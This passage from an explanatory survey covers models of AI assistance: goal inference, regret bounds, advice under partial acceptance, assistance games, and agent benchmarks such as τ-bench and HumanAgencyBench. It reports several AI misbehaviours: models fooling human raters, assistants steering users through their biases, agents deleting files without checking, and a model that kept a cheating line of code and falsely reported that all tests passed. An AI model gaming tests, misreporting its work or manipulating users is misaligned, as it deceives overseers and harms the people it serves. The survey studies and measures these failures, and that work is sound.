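The transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the goal. The assistant can observe the state and the person's actions, but not her goal. As in Gori and colleagues' model, the two take turns and the assistant tries to maximise the person's expected total reward. The person's policy need not be good. The assistant's choice depends on the whole history, not only on the present state, because something the person did ten steps ago may still be evidence about her goal.

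After each of her actions, the assistant updates the probability of every goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | history) = P(goal | earlier history) × π(action | state, goal) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% chance that the consultant is planning a visit to a client. She then opens a train timetable, which she does 60% of the time when planning a visit and 10% of the time otherwise. The two products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Z is their sum, 0.25, so the probability of a visit rises to 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%.

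The assistant can estimate figures such as the 60% by counting what she does, but this takes many repetitions. Fern and colleagues therefore start from the assumption that she is close to rational:

π(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(K × Q(action, state, goal))

Here Q is the value of taking the action and then pursuing the goal as well as possible, and K sets how strongly she favours better actions. If one action is worth 1 more than another, she is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when K = 1 and 20 times as likely when K = 3. Her observed actions then gradually replace the assumption. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for easy but tedious jobs, such as finding a folder, where most people take close to the shortest route, but less so for contract negotiations.

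### Why the best help is hard to compute

If the assistant knew the person's goal, it would only have to solve an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Without that knowledge, it needs actions that work well across several possible goals, and it has to plan for what the person's later actions may reveal. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves them in polynomial time.

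The result holds even for deterministic tasks, in which every action has one certain effect. This is surprising because determinism makes the general problem of planning with hidden information easier (it becomes NP-complete). Determinism doesn't help here because the person's choices can still be random.

The proof uses a logical formula made up of clauses, all of which must be true for the formula to be true. The person secretly picks one clause as her goal. She and the assistant then take turns setting the variables, and she sets hers by tossing a coin. The reward is 1 if her clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise. Because the assistant does not know which clause she picked, it can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

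The person in this proof gives no hint of her goal until it is too late for the assistant to use it. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. Real users usually reveal their goals within a few actions, so a shortcut often works well enough. For each goal, the assistant calculates how good each of its actions would be if that goal were certain, then averages the results using the current probabilities. The shortcut in effect assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to asking a question. Searching a few steps ahead can correct this, but it takes much more computation. In a simulation where the assistant opened doors for someone crossing a grid of rooms, the deepest search raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62% and the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

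### Help that does no harm

Fern and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee from a restricted version, the helper-action model. Each of the person's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to walk through. If the helper action suits her goal, she always accepts it and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise, she carries on as she would have without it and loses nothing. The model also assumes she is competent without help.

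Regret is how much worse an assistant does than one that knew the goal from the start. In this model, the person would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so regret is the number of offers the person rejects. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the task itself involves chance, but a short-sighted policy comes close to the best one. Under this policy, the assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done, and each time offers the action that suits the goals with the highest total starting probability.

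Each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability, for one of two reasons:

- If the offer suited at least half of the remaining probability, her refusal rules out all the goals it suited.
- If it suited less than half, then so did the action she took instead, since the assistant would otherwise have offered that one. Only goals that fit her action remain.

After n rejections, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the original probability is left. Her true goal is never ruled out, so n cannot exceed log₂(1 / P(goal)). Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty:

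expected regret ≤ H = Σ P(goal) × log₂(1 / P(goal))

For eight equally likely goals, H = 8 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The logarithm has base 2 because each rejection halves what is left. (The natural logarithm would give 2.08, which is the same entropy in a different unit and does not count rejections.)

Suppose the consultant wants one of eight client folders, which she reaches by choosing between two branches at each of three levels. At each level, the assistant offers to open one branch, and if it is wrong she opens the other. Each offer has an even chance of being right, so she rejects 1.5 offers on average and never more than three. Fern and colleagues use this kind of tree to show that no assistant can guarantee an expected regret below half the logarithm of the number of goals. The number of rejections grows very slowly as folders are added, so even with 1,024 equally likely folders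 she would reject at most ten offers.

The average is lower if some goals are more common than others. If she wants one folder 65% of the time and each of the other seven 5% of the time, the entropy falls to about 1.9 bits. An assistant that does not know these frequencies can treat all eight folders as equally likely, and she will still never have to reject more than three offers. Wrong probabilities raise the general limit that Fern and colleagues prove for expected regret. If the assistant uses the 65% and 5% figures when the folders are equally popular, that limit rises from 3 to about 3.9, although she still could not reject more than three offers in the three-level arrangement above.

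Many assistants now on sale do not fit this model. The consultant can ignore a folder shortcut, but not an email that an agent has already sent to a client or a meeting it has moved. Workspace agents that edit spreadsheets and send mail therefore violate the no-harm assumption, as did Electric Elves when it rescheduled meetings. So does one of Fern and colleagues' test cases, a simulated kitchen in which the person has to accept whatever the assistant does. Suggestions alone can also violate it, because reading a bad one takes time and a trusting user may follow it.

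### When the best action is bad advice

The helper-action model also assumes that people accept every useful offer. If they accept only some, an assistant that always recommends the best action can leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a tree of two decisions.

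The consultant first decides whether to renew a contract on its present terms or reopen negotiations. Renewing is worth 0.5 and leaves nothing more to decide. If she reopens, she must choose between an offer the client will welcome (worth 1) and one that will end the relationship (worth −1). The best plan is to reopen and make the welcome offer. Without help, she renews and gets 0.5. If she did reopen, she would choose between the offers at random, which is worth 0 on average.

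The assistant knows the right offer and recommends the best plan. She follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done alone. There are then three cases:

- She ignores the first suggestion and renews. The probability is 1 − α and the value 0.5.
- She follows both suggestions. The probability is α × α and the value 1.
- She follows the first and ignores the second. The probability is α × (1 − α) and the average value 0.

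Adding these up gives

V(α) = (1 − α)/2 + α²

| Acceptance probability α | Always recommend the best action | Allow for α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

She does worse with the assistant than without it for any α between 0 and 0.5, and she does worst at α = 0.25. The harm occurs when she follows only half the plan, because the first suggestion takes her to a choice that she handles badly alone. If the wrong offer lost her 5 instead of 1, her expected result at α = 0.25 would fall from 0.44 to 0.06.

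Dieckow and Murena's remedy is to plan for what the person will probably do. They replace the task's transition probabilities with ones that include her response:

T′(next | suggestion) = α × T(next | suggestion) + (1 − α) × Σ π_user(action) × T(next | action)

All the terms depend on the current state. The assistant then solves this altered MDP in the usual way. In the example, reopening negotiations is worth only α because she may ignore the second suggestion, so the assistant recommends it only if α is above 0.5. If the assistant knows the person's habits and acceptance probability exactly, she does at least as well as she would alone, since the assistant can always recommend what she would have done anyway.

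In practice, the assistant has to learn both. Dieckow and Murena's version keeps probabilities over many possible users, draws a sample of them, finds the best advice for each and combines the results. It updates the probabilities after each response. Suppose it gives α = 0.8 and α = 0.25 equal probability, and recommends one of two actions that the user would otherwise choose equally often. If she takes the recommended action, the probability of α = 0.8 rises only from 50% to 59%, because she might have taken it anyway. If she takes the other action, it falls to 21%.

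Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid and were attracted or repelled by landmarks. Across 20 random sets of preferences, advice that allowed for the user's behaviour earned a higher and less variable reward on average than recommending the best route. The difference was largest when users rarely followed suggestions. In a layout with strongly repellent zones, the assistant that had to learn about its user did as well as one that already knew the user, at acceptance probabilities up to 0.3. In another test, where acceptance decayed exponentially and the assistant could stay silent, it learned to save its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

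Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would follow its suggestions. Which mistake does more harm depends on the task, however. In the contract example, assuming 0.8 when the truth is 0.25 leads to a loss of 0.06, while the opposite mistake leads to a loss of 0.24. But the second mistake only forgoes a gain, whereas the first leaves the consultant worse off than if she had no assistant. All of these results come from small simulated tasks, with no real people deciding whether to trust a suggestion.

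### How bad partly followed advice can be

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) had already analysed the same mixture of advice and habit for an expert, such as a doctor, who receives recommendations from an algorithm but makes the decisions. The paper assumes the expert's current practice is known, for instance from past records, and studies how the recommendations should change with the probability that the expert follows them.

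In one of the researchers' examples, current practice leads safely to a good state. The algorithm's route reaches the same state and earns a little extra on the way, but it passes through an intermediate state that the expert does not normally visit. The researchers compare it to a newly introduced treatment. If she follows her own habit in that state, the result is permanently bad. If future rewards lose half their value at each step, current practice is worth 0.5 and the algorithm's route 0.55. An expert who follows the algorithm 90% of the time gets 0.455, and one who follows it about half the time gets 0.27. The recommendation improves on current practice only if she follows it more than 95% of the time.

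For any acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can construct a task in which advice that ignores partial acceptance does worse than current practice by at least any chosen amount. They do this by giving the future more and more weight, which increases the loss from being in the bad state.

Finding better advice is fairly easy, however. When the goal, current practice and acceptance probability are all known, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve efficiently. The designer also doesn't need to know exactly why the expert deviates, because the same recommendations are optimal whether she deviates at random or in the most damaging way possible while still following the advice with at least the stated probability. The problem is much harder if she will change her practice in only a limited number of situations, which may be the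 least favourable ones. It is then hard even to approximate how well a given set of recommendations will do.

Partial acceptance can also improve results when the expert's habits correct mistakes in the algorithm. In this model, such complementarity requires that neither the algorithm's policy nor the expert's is optimal by itself.

### Inferring biases as well as goals

A fixed acceptance probability treats good and bad advice alike. In the model of De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the person first picks the best action she can think of and then compares the advice with it. She switches with probability

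P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [Q(advice) − Q(own choice)]))

where β measures how sensitive she is to the difference. With β = 2, she switches 88% of the time if the advice looks better by 1, and 12% of the time if it looks worse by 1. Q is the value as she sees it, so a bias can make good advice look bad. The assistant therefore has to infer her biases along with her goal while the task is going on.

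One test involved planning a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of the simulated users refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether its user had this bias did better than assistants that assumed everyone had it or nobody did. Advice also beat several forms of automation, in which the assistant learned what the user wanted and then made the decisions itself, but only from 18 interactions onward. A hybrid that could either advise or change the plan directly was ahead of the automated methods from 8 interactions, partly because it could add places the user would have refused to consider.

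The second test, managing stock for three products over 50 rounds, gave a less simple result. The simulated users were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand.

| Who makes the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 123.7 |
| The assistant, after watching the user for 10 rounds | 165.6 |
| The assistant, handing single decisions back when unsure | 163.1 |
| The user, with advice | 185.5 |
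| The user with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
| An assistant that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Adding automation to advice raised the reward for a given amount of user effort, and the hybrid was ahead of the other methods from 19 user decisions until just before the end. But advice alone earned more over the complete task. De Peuter and Kaski note that the hybrid is also less safe, because the user cannot stop a bad direct action as she can reject bad advice. That protection depends on her recognising bad advice, and the formula used to simulate users made them likely to do so.

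Some apparently irrational behaviour comes from forgetting. If the consultant opens the same email three times, she may be having second thoughts, or she may have forgotten what it said. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. Its simulated users had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it and walk to the matching exit. At each step, they had a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. With perfect memory, they looked once and went straight to the exit. At a 40% chance of forgetting they looked for longer, at 70% they went back to check, and at 100% they guessed without looking.

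These differences were large enough for an assistant to estimate the chance of forgetting from the user's movements. The estimate's average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. The assistant could then do nothing, give a reminder for a small penalty, or recommend an action for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It mostly gave direct advice to users who forgot almost everything, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once. Zhu and colleagues gave the assistant the correct form of the memory model, so it had to learn only one number. The results show that such a number can be recovered from behaviour, but real forgetting is unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

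### Assistance games

In these models the person has a fixed way of behaving, to which the assistant adapts. An assistance game treats her as a second player who can adapt as well. Both players receive the same reward, but it depends on parameters θ that only she knows at the start. They try to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

where π_H is the human's policy, π_R the assistant's, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. As the assistant does not know θ, it can gain by watching her, asking her or leaving her room to correct it. She can also gain by acting informatively, for example by arranging the first meeting herself to show what she wants. If her policy is fixed, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, much like a hidden-goal MDP.

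*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. A model trained on ratings can gain by fooling the raters. Assistance games remove this incentive because the reward depends on what the person actually wants, not on whether she approves. However, somebody has to supply the true reward during training, which is possible in a simulation where the designer has chosen the goal.

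Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of a house, but both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns one point, and each wrong change loses one.

A standard learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. After several adjustments, the assistant built about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

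AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program for games such as chess and Go, then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

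The simulated human had to resemble real players, and the researchers compared several ways of creating one. They had records of only 18 building sessions by five people.

| Builder | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes, working alone |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80% |
| Simulated human that maximises reward (PPO) | 99% |
| Simulated human that imitates the recorded players | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 75% |

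The combined model was the closest in speed and also predicted individual actions fairly well, so the final assistant was trained with it. In simulation, that assistant reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that learned to copy a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

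The method can therefore handle a very large number of goals if they have a regular structure. The comparison with copying is weaker evidence, because the copying assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full training from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game. For language-model assistants, they only propose a method, in which one model would play the user and another would judge whether the user's task was completed. Few of the consultant's goals are as definite as a house plan, which shows exactly which blocks are right.

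### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything in this section relies on a model of how the person behaves, and an error in that model can make the assistant confidently wrong. In the timetable example, suppose the consultant checks trains equally often whatever she is doing. Opening the timetable is then no evidence about her plans, but the assistant's estimate still rises from 30% to 72%. More checks make the mistake worse. After the third, the estimate reaches 99%, which is above the earlier example's 98% threshold for sending invitations without asking.

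De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an assistant cannot always identify both a person's biases and her rewards from her behaviour, however much of it the assistant observes. If the consultant declines every morning meeting, she may dislike mornings, or she may wrongly believe that the early train is always late. She behaves the same way in both cases, but the assistant should keep her mornings free in the first and show her the train's punctuality figures in the second. To tell the cases apart, the assistant has to ask her, or its designer has to build in an assumption.

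This objection has several partial answers. An assistant can assign probabilities to many kinds of user, as Dieckow and Murena's does. When they paired it with a user its model did not describe, one who acted at random, it did about as well as recommending the best route. A designer can also train an assistant with one simulated human and test it with others. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with eight and found that most of the assistants were still helpful. These tests cover only the errors that someone thought to simulate. De Peuter and Kaski rely on advice as a safeguard, since a person can reject a suggestion based on a false picture of her. However, they did not test errors in their model of how the user makes decisions, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human being.

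### Helping or steering

A model accurate enough to predict when someone will accept advice can also show how to get her to accept it. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that an assistant could use such a model to exploit a person's biases and weaken her control.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives an everyday example of this kind of help. A man wants to eat healthily and asks an automated car to take him to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where he would take over the controls, stop and later regret it. The car predicts this and takes a detour that is two steps longer. He notices but lets it continue, because overriding the car is more trouble than the delay.

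In the model, he changes his mind because of how he discounts future rewards. He divides the value of a reward by 1 + γt, where t is the waiting time. Suppose γ = 1, the doughnut is worth 6 to him, and the vegan meal is worth 10 but comes three steps later. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the meal 10/9 ≈ 1.1, so he prefers the meal. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 10/4 = 2.5, so he prefers the doughnut. If he discounted by a fixed percentage per step, his preference would never reverse.

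Çelikok and colleagues require that the assistant never remove an option from the human. He can override the car at any time, but it has chosen a detour just small enough that he will not bother. A company paid by the doughnut shop could use the same calculation to route him past its door. The right to override therefore protects him only against steering that is worse for him than the effort of objecting. Telling him the reason for the detour would protect him better, although the researchers point out that aligning a person's beliefs with the assistant's can be burdensome.

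In an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded only for what the person really wants, so it gains nothing by working against them. This leaves open which of the person's wishes count. If a man wants a vegan meal when he sets out but a doughnut when he reaches the shop, the designer has to decide which wish his car should serve.

The theory also assumes that the assistant cannot change what people want. Fern and colleagues state this assumption in their method for inferring goals, and Laidlaw and colleagues fix the goal at the start of each game. The assumption may fail in real use. If the assistant keeps proposing afternoon meetings, the consultant may come to prefer them, or stop considering anything else. Her goals then become easier to predict, their entropy falls, and she rejects fewer offers. The assistant has improved as measured by regret, even if it has only narrowed what she asks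 for.

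## Benchmarks and simulated users

The theory shows what an assistant should do if its model of the person is right. To find out what an actual assistant does, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks for assistants have four parts:

- a task environment, such as a copy of a shop's order database, which the agent reads and changes through software tools;
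- a simulated user, today usually a language model with written instructions about whom to play and what to ask for;
- a scoring rule, which may be a program that checks the result or another language model that judges it;
- repeated runs, because a language model can handle a request well once and badly the next time.

A test can score the assistant's decision (whether it asked before deleting a file), the final state of the environment (whether the right file is gone) or the effect on a person (whether she is better off). Benchmarks score the first two because a test without real people cannot measure the effect on them.

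### One task, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put a language-model agent between a simulated customer and a company's database. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task contains a customer with a history and preferences, a goal such as moving to an earlier flight, and rules that the agent must follow. With invented details, an airline task might go like this:

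1. The test program loads a database in which Ms Ito, a frequent flyer, has a seat on Friday's 5 p.m. flight.
2. A language model plays Ms Ito. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, are to get an earlier flight on the same day for at most $100 extra. It begins by asking to change a booking.
3. The agent asks for the booking number and looks up the reservation with a tool.
4. It finds a noon flight for $80 extra and a 2 p.m. flight for $120 extra. It describes both, and the simulated customer chooses noon.
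5. The airline's rules require the customer's explicit consent to any change, so the agent asks for it and then changes the booking.
6. The conversation ends, and a program compares the database with the correct result that the task's author recorded.

The agent succeeds only if the two match exactly and its messages contain any information the customer needed, such as the price. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a program checks for this information by searching the messages for fixed pieces of text.

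This rule scores the final state and a few required facts. It is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it can be wrong. An agent that writes "eighty dollars" may fail a search for "80". If the rules forbid the requested change, the correct final database is the original one, so an agent that did nothing could pass. Some tasks also contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public ranking of agents, uses only a curated part of the 50 airline tasks because this gives a more reliable estimate.

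Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a second version in June 2025, in which the agent also has to guide the user through a shared task. The third version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026. It corrects some of the older tasks and, according to Sierra, adds spoken conversations and tasks in which the agent must find what it needs in a large collection of company documents.

According to Sierra, the best text agents succeed on about 85% of the customer-service tasks on the first try, and the best voice agent improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The new banking tasks are harder because agents have to search through documents. When Sierra reported on these tasks, the best agent still had about 63 percentage points to gain. In the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a later ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max came first with 51.3%, less than a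 point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

At 85%, about one customer in seven does not get the right result. A company that handles the same request hundreds of times also needs to know whether the agent gets it right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate tries at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent,

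pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.8, the chance that all eight tries succeed is only 17%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. The second figure is useful if someone can pick the best of eight drafts, but not for a task like changing Ms Ito's flight, because the airline cannot make the change eight times and keep the best result.

The 17% assumes that every task is equally hard. Agents with the same average can differ greatly:

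| How the agent does on the tasks | One try | All eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 17% |
| It always succeeds on half of them, and 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 51% |
| It always succeeds on four fifths of them, and never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

If tries at the same task are independent, the lowest possible value for an average of 80% is 17%. The agent in the last row is the easiest to use safely, because a designer can find out which tasks it always fails and send those to a person, whereas the agent in the first row can fail any task.

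In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in τ-bench, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25% on retail tasks. Scores for repeated success can also distinguish agents that otherwise score similarly. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites results from APIFlow-Bench, which runs each task five times. The agents' scores spanned 7 percentage points when the best of the five runs counted, but 44 points when all five had to succeed.

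### Asking for help and leaving decisions to the user

A task score does not show whether the agent asked for help at the right moments. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, measured this directly. Each agent answered every question both alone and with help, and it also chose whether to ask for help. The missed-support error is the probability that the agent did not ask, given that help would have improved its answer:

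missed-support error = P(does not ask | help would improve the answer)

In three of the four tasks, "improve" meant turning a wrong answer into a right one. In the other task (third row below), it meant bringing a plan closer to a reference plan.

| Task | Help available | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a patient | More history, examination and test results | 70.8% | 52.8% | 27.6% |
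| Answering questions about a table | Database queries | 10.8% | 42.5% | 63.3% |
| Planning housework | Locations of objects in the home | 57.7% | 34.2% | 46.3% |
| Solving competition mathematics | Hints from a stronger model | 71.4% | 14.3% | 36.9% |

No model consistently asked for help at the right time, even when it asked often. For every 1,000 mathematics problems, help would have corrected about 42 of Gemini's answers. Gemini asked for help on 654 problems, including about 36 of those 42. The other 618 requests did not correct anything.

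The measure also doesn't count correct diagnoses that become wrong after help. Help corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but Qwen's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the extra information must have turned about 11% of its answers from right to wrong. An agent that always asked for help would have had a missed-support error of zero, even though its diagnoses would have been slightly worse.

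Kiyani and colleagues let a separate program, rather than the agent, decide when to ask for help. The program estimates how likely help is to improve an answer and requests it when the estimate is above a threshold. It also requests help in a small random share of the other cases, because it can only learn whether help would have mattered by getting it. If it checks one in ten of those cases, each result counts ten times when it adjusts the threshold. The researchers prove that this keeps the missed-support error close to a target the designer sets, whatever the order or mix of tasks. A version that learned from the wording of the tasks asked for help less often than the agents did on their own, at the same error rate, in all 12 combinations of model and task.

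This study scored the decision to ask for help by comparing two final answers. It used older, smaller models and simulated all the help, so it was always available.

Some decisions should stay with the user even if the assistant could make them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they regard as supporting people's control over their own lives. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and selected 500 varied messages from those. The model o3 then graded each reply out of ten, subtracting points for each fault on a list.

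| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps the user learn instead of giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to act as a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% |

In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, says she will act on the answer, and gives reasons why the model should decide, such as being under stress. Models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Scores also varied widely within one company, from 48.8% for OpenAI's o3 to 2.1% for its GPT-4.1 mini. Strong support of one kind did not imply strong support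 of another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money.

These scores rate single replies. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. Unlike the threshold rules described earlier, the grading scheme has no penalty for interrupting, so the scores don't measure whether a question was worth asking. Testing whether a reluctant reply leads to a freer or better decision would require an experiment with people.

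### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, asked whether agents avoid actions they know are dangerous. They collected 328 records of agents doing something risky. In one, a user with a full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. A language model simulated the agents' tools. The researchers then gave three tests based on these records to nine models released between 2023 and early 2025.

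| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judge whether a short description of the action is risky | Above 98% |
| Identification | Judge whether a full record of the agent's steps is risky | 60.3–88.4% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and carry on safely | 4.8–25.6% |

The gap between identifying risks and avoiding them was not clearly smaller in more capable models, but its size is uncertain. Every record contained a risk, so a model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly on the knowledge and identification tests. Passing the execution test required the highest of four safety grades from another language model. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so a pass rate of 13% does not mean that agents act dangerously in 87% of ordinary tasks.

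The improvement from simple remedies is stronger evidence that the models had knowledge they were not using. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 18.3% of the execution tests without special instructions, 55.2% with safety instructions, and 79.6% when a second copy of the model checked each proposed action against a short description of the situation. These figures don't measure how often the checker would have blocked harmless work. The execution tests score decisions, and a language model estimates their consequences.

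Newer models do better when someone openly suggests something unsafe. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, most of them released in September or October 2026, on 240 team tasks. The agent does three versions of each task, first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where one member causes a problem. That member is a program that chooses from fixed lines based on how language-model judges label the agent's last message. Code checks the final state, and the score counts only tasks that the agent can solve alone, which helps to separate teamwork from ability.

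The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6% with its default settings and 82.2% with more reasoning. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted pressure to take unsafe shortcuts in at least 93% of tests. They passed 97% of tasks they started themselves, but 81% of the same tasks when they took over from a weaker model that had already cheated. The weaker model had, for example, added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over one such task, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

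In 45% of the 5,094 failed runs across all 18 models, the agent had recognised the problem before it failed. Among the leading models, the share was 62%. To reduce such failures, designers need to change what agents do about the problems they notice, and warnings alone may not be enough.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

For six tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the agents with the participants in the earlier studies on which they had based those tasks. They did not give their own benchmark to people.

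| Task and measure of success | People | Leading models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting when a doctor wants a lumbar puncture without a recent platelet count | 79% of 1,013 nurses and doctors | 100% | 100% |
| Refusing a superior's request to pad a budget | About half of 77 accountants | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the best joint deal in a negotiation | 1 of 13 pairs | 24% | 21% |
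| Noticing a patient's allergy to an opioid | 55% of 86 pairs of hospital staff | 100% | 100% |
| Diagnosing and treating fluid pressing on the heart | 2 of 5 groups of trainee doctors | 100% | 86% |
| Working out who caused a car crash from shared clues | 14 of 15 groups of students | 100% | 71% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are good teammates by this standard, but several of the comparisons favour the agents. The trainee doctors had to find the patient's signs themselves, whereas a simulated nurse told the agents all her findings. The human negotiators were bargaining for their own points, while the agents had instructions to maximise the joint total. The nurses and doctors in the first row only said what they would do in a written case. The car-crash result also depends on a helpful teammate, because the models named the right driver in only 20% of runs when the simulated teammate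 became upset and went quiet.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated customers are more patient than real ones. They normally read every message, answer every question and stay until the end. Suppose an agent asks five questions and 10% of the remaining real customers give up after each one. Only 59% would reach the end, so an agent that succeeds with 85% of patient customers would succeed with about 50% of real ones. A simulated user can also make an agent look worse than it is, for instance by failing to pass on a detail from its instructions or by agreeing to the wrong flight.

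Developers often check whether simulated users follow their instructions rather than whether they behave like real customers. For *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks, two people read 100 conversations and gave the simulated user an average of 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to its instructions and inventing nothing. If an agent asked about something outside the instructions, the simulated user said it did not know. *Lost in Simulation*, which used τ-bench for its evaluations, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. An 85% success rate with simulated customers is therefore a poor forecast of how many real customers would get what they wanted.

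Some benchmarks simulate messier conditions. *τ-Voice* gives simulated callers different accents and noisy surroundings, and lets them interrupt the agent. Even with clear sound, voice agents completed only 31% to 51% of its 278 tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text, though part of this gap may come from differences between the models rather than from speech itself. Wu and colleagues varied the workload. In an earlier round of tests, three leading models dealt with problems that were nobody's job in 92% of runs on a quiet day, but in only 72% when they had other work and routine messages kept arriving. Small changes in wording can also matter. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for clarifying questions in HumanAgencyBench, but scored lower when almost anything was added to the user's message, such as a word limit.

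A designer can check how much the results depend on simulated users by repeating some of the tests with people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their building assistant.

### Wrong grades and missing harms

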